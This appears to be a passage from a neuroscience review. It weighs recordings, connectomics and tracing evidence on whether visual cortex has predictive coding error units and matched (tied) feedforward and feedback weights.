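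Other OpenScope recordings are more favourable to predictive coding. For *Responses to Pattern-Violating Visual Stimuli Evolve Differently Over Days*, Gillon and colleagues (2024) imaged mouse V1 while the animals watched repeated sequences of small striped patches, some of which broke the pattern. Many neurons responded differently to the violations. Over several days, the cell bodies became less sensitive to them, while the far ends of the dendrites, where much of the feedback arrives, became more sensitive. Adaptation alone would not readily produce opposite changes in two parts of the same kind of cell. The result fits models that compute errors within dendrites, like that of Mikulasch and colleagues, better than it fits the 1999 model, which has separate error units.

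Responses to missing stimuli are also hard to attribute to adaptation, because the neurons have no stimulus to adapt to. Petro and colleagues describe an experiment in which mouse V1 learned a sequence of gratings and then produced activity specific to an element that the experimenters had left out. This activity shows that V1 takes part in prediction, though circuits within V1 could have learned the sequence without feedback from higher areas.

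In *Neural mechanisms of predictive processing* (2025), a large group of researchers from both sides proposed a joint OpenScope experiment to test whether violations of sequence, violations of the link between movement and vision, and omissions involve the same mechanisms. If they do not, the results from running mice and from grating sequences may both be correct, but for different circuits.

Human brain imaging adds support only for the broad claim. In *Decreasing predictability of visual motion enhances feed-forward processing in visual cortex*, Kellermann, Scholle and colleagues (2016) scanned 35 people who watched a ball bounce around a frame. The estimated influence of V1 on the motion area V5 (also called MT) grew when the motion was less predictable, but only when people had to press a button at each change of direction. The least predictable motion also contained about 1.6 times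 as many changes of direction, which could explain part of the effect.

*Retinotopic biases in contextual feedback signals to V1* reports that human V1 carries information about scenes and objects that did not come directly from the eye. That information must have come from higher areas or from elsewhere in V1, and neither route requires cells to subtract it from their input.

### Recording from the cells that project forward

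After half a century of recordings from visual cortex, nobody can say whether it contains Rao and Ballard's error units. Shipp thinks this is because physiologists usually group neurons by the features they prefer, such as orientation or direction of motion. A value unit and its error unit would share those preferences, so averaging over all the cells that prefer vertical edges mixes the two and hides the difference.

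A cell's projections are a better guide to its role. If errors travel up the hierarchy and predictions travel down, cells that project to the next area must be error units, and cells that project back must carry predictions. In the version of the model without error units, the cells that project forward are value units.

Silencing V2 fibres while recording only from V1 cells that project to V2 could distinguish these forms. For a stimulus that V2 predicts well, an error unit should start to respond when the prediction disappears, while a value unit should keep responding, perhaps a little less. Most of the silencing experiments mixed these cells with their neighbours, which may partly explain why the same loss of feedback raised some responses and lowered others.

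## Anatomy: are the two directions of connection matched?

Tied weights also imply a pattern of wiring, which anatomists can look for without recording any activity. A connection can be "reciprocal" in several senses. In the weakest sense, fibres run both ways between two areas. In a stronger sense, cells with similar preferences, such as for vertical edges, connect in both directions. In the strongest sense, the same two cells contact each other. Taken literally, W = Uᵀ also requires those two contacts to be equally strong and to link a value unit with an error unit.

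Suppose that, for vertical edges, V1 has two error units, A1 and A2, and V2 has two value units, B1 and B2. A1 sends errors to B1, and A2 sends errors to B2, but B1 sends predictions to A2, and B2 sends predictions to A1. All the weights are 1.

```
U  = | 0  1 |     Uᵀ = | 0  1 |     W = | 1  0 |
     | 1  0 |          | 1  0 |         | 0  1 |
```

Every connection joins cells with the same preference, but no two cells contact each other in both directions, and inference is unstable. If B1 becomes slightly too active, it lowers the error at A2, which lowers B2's activity. B2's weaker prediction then raises the error at A1, which drives B1 even higher. This runaway disappears if each cell connects to both cells in the other group at half strength, because then only the average activity of each group matters. Matching between groups of similar cells might therefore be enough if each cell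 contacts many cells in the other group.

### Connections between areas

In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen mapped 305 connections among 32 areas of macaque visual cortex, most of them in reciprocal pairs. Later tracing found exceptions. Rockland (2022), in *Notes on Visual Cortical Feedback and Feedforward Connections*, lists four areas of the temporal lobe (TEO, TE, TF and TH) that project to V1 but receive no direct projection from it. Auditory and parietal areas also send one-way fibres to the parts of V1 and V2 that handle peripheral vision. If these fibres carry predictions, the weights can't be tied there, because U has entries where W has none. The errors could still return through the areas in between.

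Feedback axons also tend to spread widely, and the area they reach does not coincide with the area that projects forward to their source. With tied weights, a V2 cell would receive errors from exactly the part of V1 to which it sends predictions.

In *Predictive coding explains asymmetric connectivity in the brain*, Khan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue that connections that skip levels are useful. They added predictive feedback to a convolutional network that finds where to grasp an object. With moderately noisy images, feedback that skipped some layers usually helped more than feedback between neighbouring layers. But in their network, the error at the lower layer still corrects the layer that made the prediction. The simulation therefore supports long-range feedback but doesn't show that one-way feedback would work.

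### Cells with similar preferences

The best data on individual cells come from a single mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* reports that the MICrONS project recorded about 75,000 neurons in V1 and three higher areas while the mouse watched videos. The researchers then used an electron microscope to reconstruct more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses in the same tissue.

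Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used these data to test whether connected cells respond alike. They took 148 excitatory cells with hand-corrected axon reconstructions and 4,811 of the cells those axons formed synapses on. They compared these connected cells with others whose dendrites passed within 5 micrometres of the same axon without forming a synapse. This comparison was needed because an axon may simply grow into a neighbourhood where most cells have similar preferences.

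Connected cells responded more alike than these unconnected cells did, in both directions between V1 and the higher areas. Tied weights would produce this pattern, but so would any learning rule that strengthens synapses between cells that are active together.

Similarity in tuning barely predicts the strength of a synapse. Across 6,608 connected pairs, its correlation with synapse size, a proxy for strength, was 0.032. If the two synapses running in opposite directions between a pair of neurons had nothing in common except this dependence on similarity, their sizes would correlate at about 0.032 × 0.032, or 0.001. Similar tuning therefore can't explain why their strengths would match, if they do.

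Other studies find matching on a coarser scale. In *Stream-specific feedback inputs to the primate primary visual cortex*, Federer, Ta'afua and colleagues (2021) traced feedback that follows the division of primate vision into parallel streams. In mice, *Interdigitating Modules for Visual Processing During Locomotion and Rest in Mouse V1* reports that feedback from a motor area avoids certain patches in the top layer of V1, as do the dendrites of V1 cells that project to that area.

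### Loops through the same cells

In *A direct interareal feedback-to-feedforward circuit in primate visual cortex*, Siu, Balsor and colleagues (2021) tested whether V2 cells directly contact the V1 cells that project to V2. They infected those V1 cells in three macaques with a modified rabies virus that crosses only one synapse backwards, so it marks only the cells that send direct input to those V1 cells.

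The virus reached V2 in all three animals. In two of them it reached no other higher visual area, and in the third it marked only seven cells beyond V2, which probably contacted V2 cells rather than the V1 cells that project to V2. V2 cells therefore do contact those V1 cells, and other higher visual areas hardly do. But the contacts are sparse. Of the cortical inputs from more than 0.4 millimetres away, 8.4% came from V2 and the rest from V1 itself.

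The method can't show whether a V1 cell projects to the same V2 cells that contact it. Siu and colleagues think indirect loops are more likely, because forward fibres end mainly in layer 4 and lower layer 3 of V2, while feedback starts in other layers. They add that predictive coding doesn't need direct loops, since local cells could relay the errors to the feedback cells. The four populations in the 1999 paper also include separate cells for forward and feedback connections.

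Young, Belbut and colleagues (2021), in *Laminar-specific cortico-cortical loops in mouse visual cortex*, measured the strength of the connections. They made the axons from one area sensitive to light, then recorded from pairs of neighbouring cells in the area where those axons ended. One cell in each pair projected back to the area the axons came from, and the other projected elsewhere.

In layers 5 and 6, the cells that projected back received stronger input than their neighbours in seven of eight comparisons. For example, when light activated feedback from one group of higher areas, the voltage rose by 10.2 millivolts in layer 6 cells that projected back and by 4.3 millivolts in their neighbours. In layers 2 and 3, none of the four comparisons showed this preference, and one showed the reverse. These comparisons are between types of cell, so they don't show that any two individual cells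 contact each other.

Rockland wrote in 2022 that it was still unknown how often individual neurons connect in loops. A direct test of tied weights would have to compare the strengths of the two synapses between pairs of reciprocally connected neurons in different areas, and no experiment appears to have done this. The MICrONS reconstruction could eventually allow such a test, but both cells in each pair would need accurate axons, and Ding and colleagues had only 148 corrected axons.

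### Assigning the units to layers

In 2012 Andre Bastos and colleagues proposed a mapping of predictive coding onto the layers of cortex. *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry* gives the usual simple version, which assigns errors to superficial pyramidal cells (the main excitatory cells of cortex) and predictions to deep ones, as Mumford had. Shipp has a more detailed scheme, based mainly on areas such as V2 and V4 in primates:

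| Layer | Cells | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| 3A and 5 | feedback cells | precision |
| 3B | cells projecting forward | errors |
| 3B | local cells | current estimate (value units) |
| 4 | small local cells | errors |
| 6 | feedback cells | predictions |

In this version, the value units sit beside the error units in layer 3B, and the deep cells only relay the value units' estimates. The claim that error units are in the upper layers and value units in the deep layers is therefore too simple, even for a supporter of the mapping.

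The scheme fits the separation between cells that project forward and cells that project back. According to Rockland, fewer than 1% of the labelled cells in V2 projected to both V1 and V4, as did 2.2% of those in V3. Shipp also cites a tracing study of area TEO in monkeys, where cells projecting forward to TE had only short side branches, while other cells formed the longer connections within TEO. One would expect this if value units share information across an area and error units act locally.

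The scheme's designers chose each role with the anatomy in view, so the fit is less impressive than it looks. Siu and colleagues found that only about 5% of the V2 cells in direct contact with forward-projecting V1 cells were in layer 6, although that layer contains the most feedback cells in V2. Layer 5 contained 54% and the superficial layers 40%. Shipp takes this as support for his scheme, in which layers 3A and 5 send precision straight to the error units. This leaves an important gap, because the predictions from layer 6 must then travel from the deep layers of V1 up to layer 3 by a route that he describes as poorly specified.

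The mouse cortex fits the scheme less well. Its forward and feedback projections both start in layers 2 to 6, and *Distinct organization of two cortico-cortical feedback pathways* found that feedback from the higher area LM reaches every layer of V1, including a little in layer 4, which feedback is supposed to avoid. The preference for loops that Young and colleagues measured is also missing from the superficial layers, where the scheme puts the error units. Yet the clearest physiological evidence for error neurons comes from those layers of mouse V1. Shipp notes that V1 is an awkward test case because its layers are unusual and it has no lower cortical area to predict.

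### The missing minus sign

Predictions have to inhibit error units, but as Spratling objected, the cells that send feedback are excitatory and contact few inhibitory neurons. Rockland mentions only a few exceptions in V2. To subtract a prediction, feedback must excite local inhibitory cells, which then suppress the error units.

Routing the prediction through an inhibitory cell changes what a matched weight would look like. Suppose a value unit excites an inhibitory cell with strength 0.5, and that cell inhibits an error unit with strength 2. The prediction weight is the product, 1. With tied weights, the synapse from the error unit back to the value unit also has strength 1. An anatomist who measured all three synapses would find strengths of 0.5, 2 and 1, with no two matching, even though the circuit is perfectly tied. The Kolen–Pollack rule also becomes harder to apply, because the synapse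 between the value unit and the inhibitory cell has no direct access to the error unit's activity.

If separate cells signal positive and negative errors, the detour moves. Feedback can excite a negative-error cell directly. But that cell's own output, which is also excitatory, has to lower the value unit's activity, so it needs an inhibitory cell in the higher area. For a positive weight, the routes are:

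| Cell in the lower area | Prediction arrives | Signal returns to the higher value unit |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-error cell | through an inhibitory cell | directly |
| Negative-error cell | directly | through an inhibitory cell |
| Value unit, in the version without error units | directly | directly |

Only the version without error units has two cells that excite each other directly. In that version, inhibition within each area does the subtracting. Ding and colleagues found excitatory connections between similar cells in both directions, and these fit this version most naturally. But they don't rule out error units, since direct feedback could also excite negative-error cells or carry precision, as Siu and colleagues suggest.

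Recent evidence from mice gives some support to the versions with error units. Vasile, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (2026), in *Direct cortical feedforward and feedback pathways differentially shape visual responses*, used light to activate axons running between V1 and a higher area, PM. Activating the feedback axons was more likely to change the responses of V1 cells that project to PM than the responses of neighbouring cells. It excited some of the cells that project to PM and inhibited others. Activating the V1 axons preferentially excited the PM cells that project back to V1. Feedback should have opposite effects on positive- and negative-error cells, but the experiment did not test whether each cell's response depended on its tuning, as subtraction requires.

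Selective inhibition also needs inhibitory cells that contact the right targets. Vasile and colleagues doubt that cortex has enough of these cells to give each pair of areas its own pool, and suggest that related areas share pools. Sharing limits what feedback can subtract. If one inhibitory cell carried all the predictions in the first example, where the prediction weights are 1, 0, 2 and 3, each weight would be the product of one strength into that cell and one strength out of it. To produce the 0, one of its two strengths would have to be zero, which would also erase the 1 or the 3. A circuit needs at least as many inhibitory cells as there are independent patterns to subtract.

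The effect of feedback also depends on which inhibitory cells it targets. Feedback from LM to V1 targets inhibitory cells that contain somatostatin, whereas feedback from motor cortex to touch cortex targets those that contain the peptide VIP, which mainly inhibit other inhibitory cells. Excitatory feedback could therefore suppress pyramidal cells in one area and release them from inhibition in another. Petro and colleagues report that in the superficial layers of mouse V1, feedback excites pyramidal cells and one common type of inhibitory cell about equally. Forward pathways are much more biased towards the inhibitory cells, although in the model feedback has to do the subtracting.

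Vasile and colleagues found that feedback multiplied the responses of the V1 cells it excited by about 1.4 on average, with little additive effect. *The phantastic organ* argues that predictive coding should make feedback effects nonlinear and forward effects linear, because predictions enter the errors through a nonlinear function while errors act linearly on the estimates. But the linear 1999 network can't multiply responses in this way.

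### What anatomy can rule out

Some areas project to V1 but receive no direct projection back, so not every feedback synapse in cortex has a return synapse between the same two cells. Anatomy can't rule out tied weights in the looser sense that matters for inference, where the total effect of one group of cells on another roughly matches the effect in the other direction. This is because inference tolerates a fair amount of mismatch, and comparing only synapse sizes can miss a match that involves inhibitory cells.

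A better test would measure the effects of the connections directly. Experimenters could activate a small group of V2 cells and map which V1 cells they suppress, then activate those V1 cells and map which V2 cells they excite. Fişek and colleagues have done the first of these experiments in mice, with groups of cells in LM. If the two maps were unrelated even for groups of similar cells, the assumption of tied weights would be wrong however the inhibitory cells were arranged.
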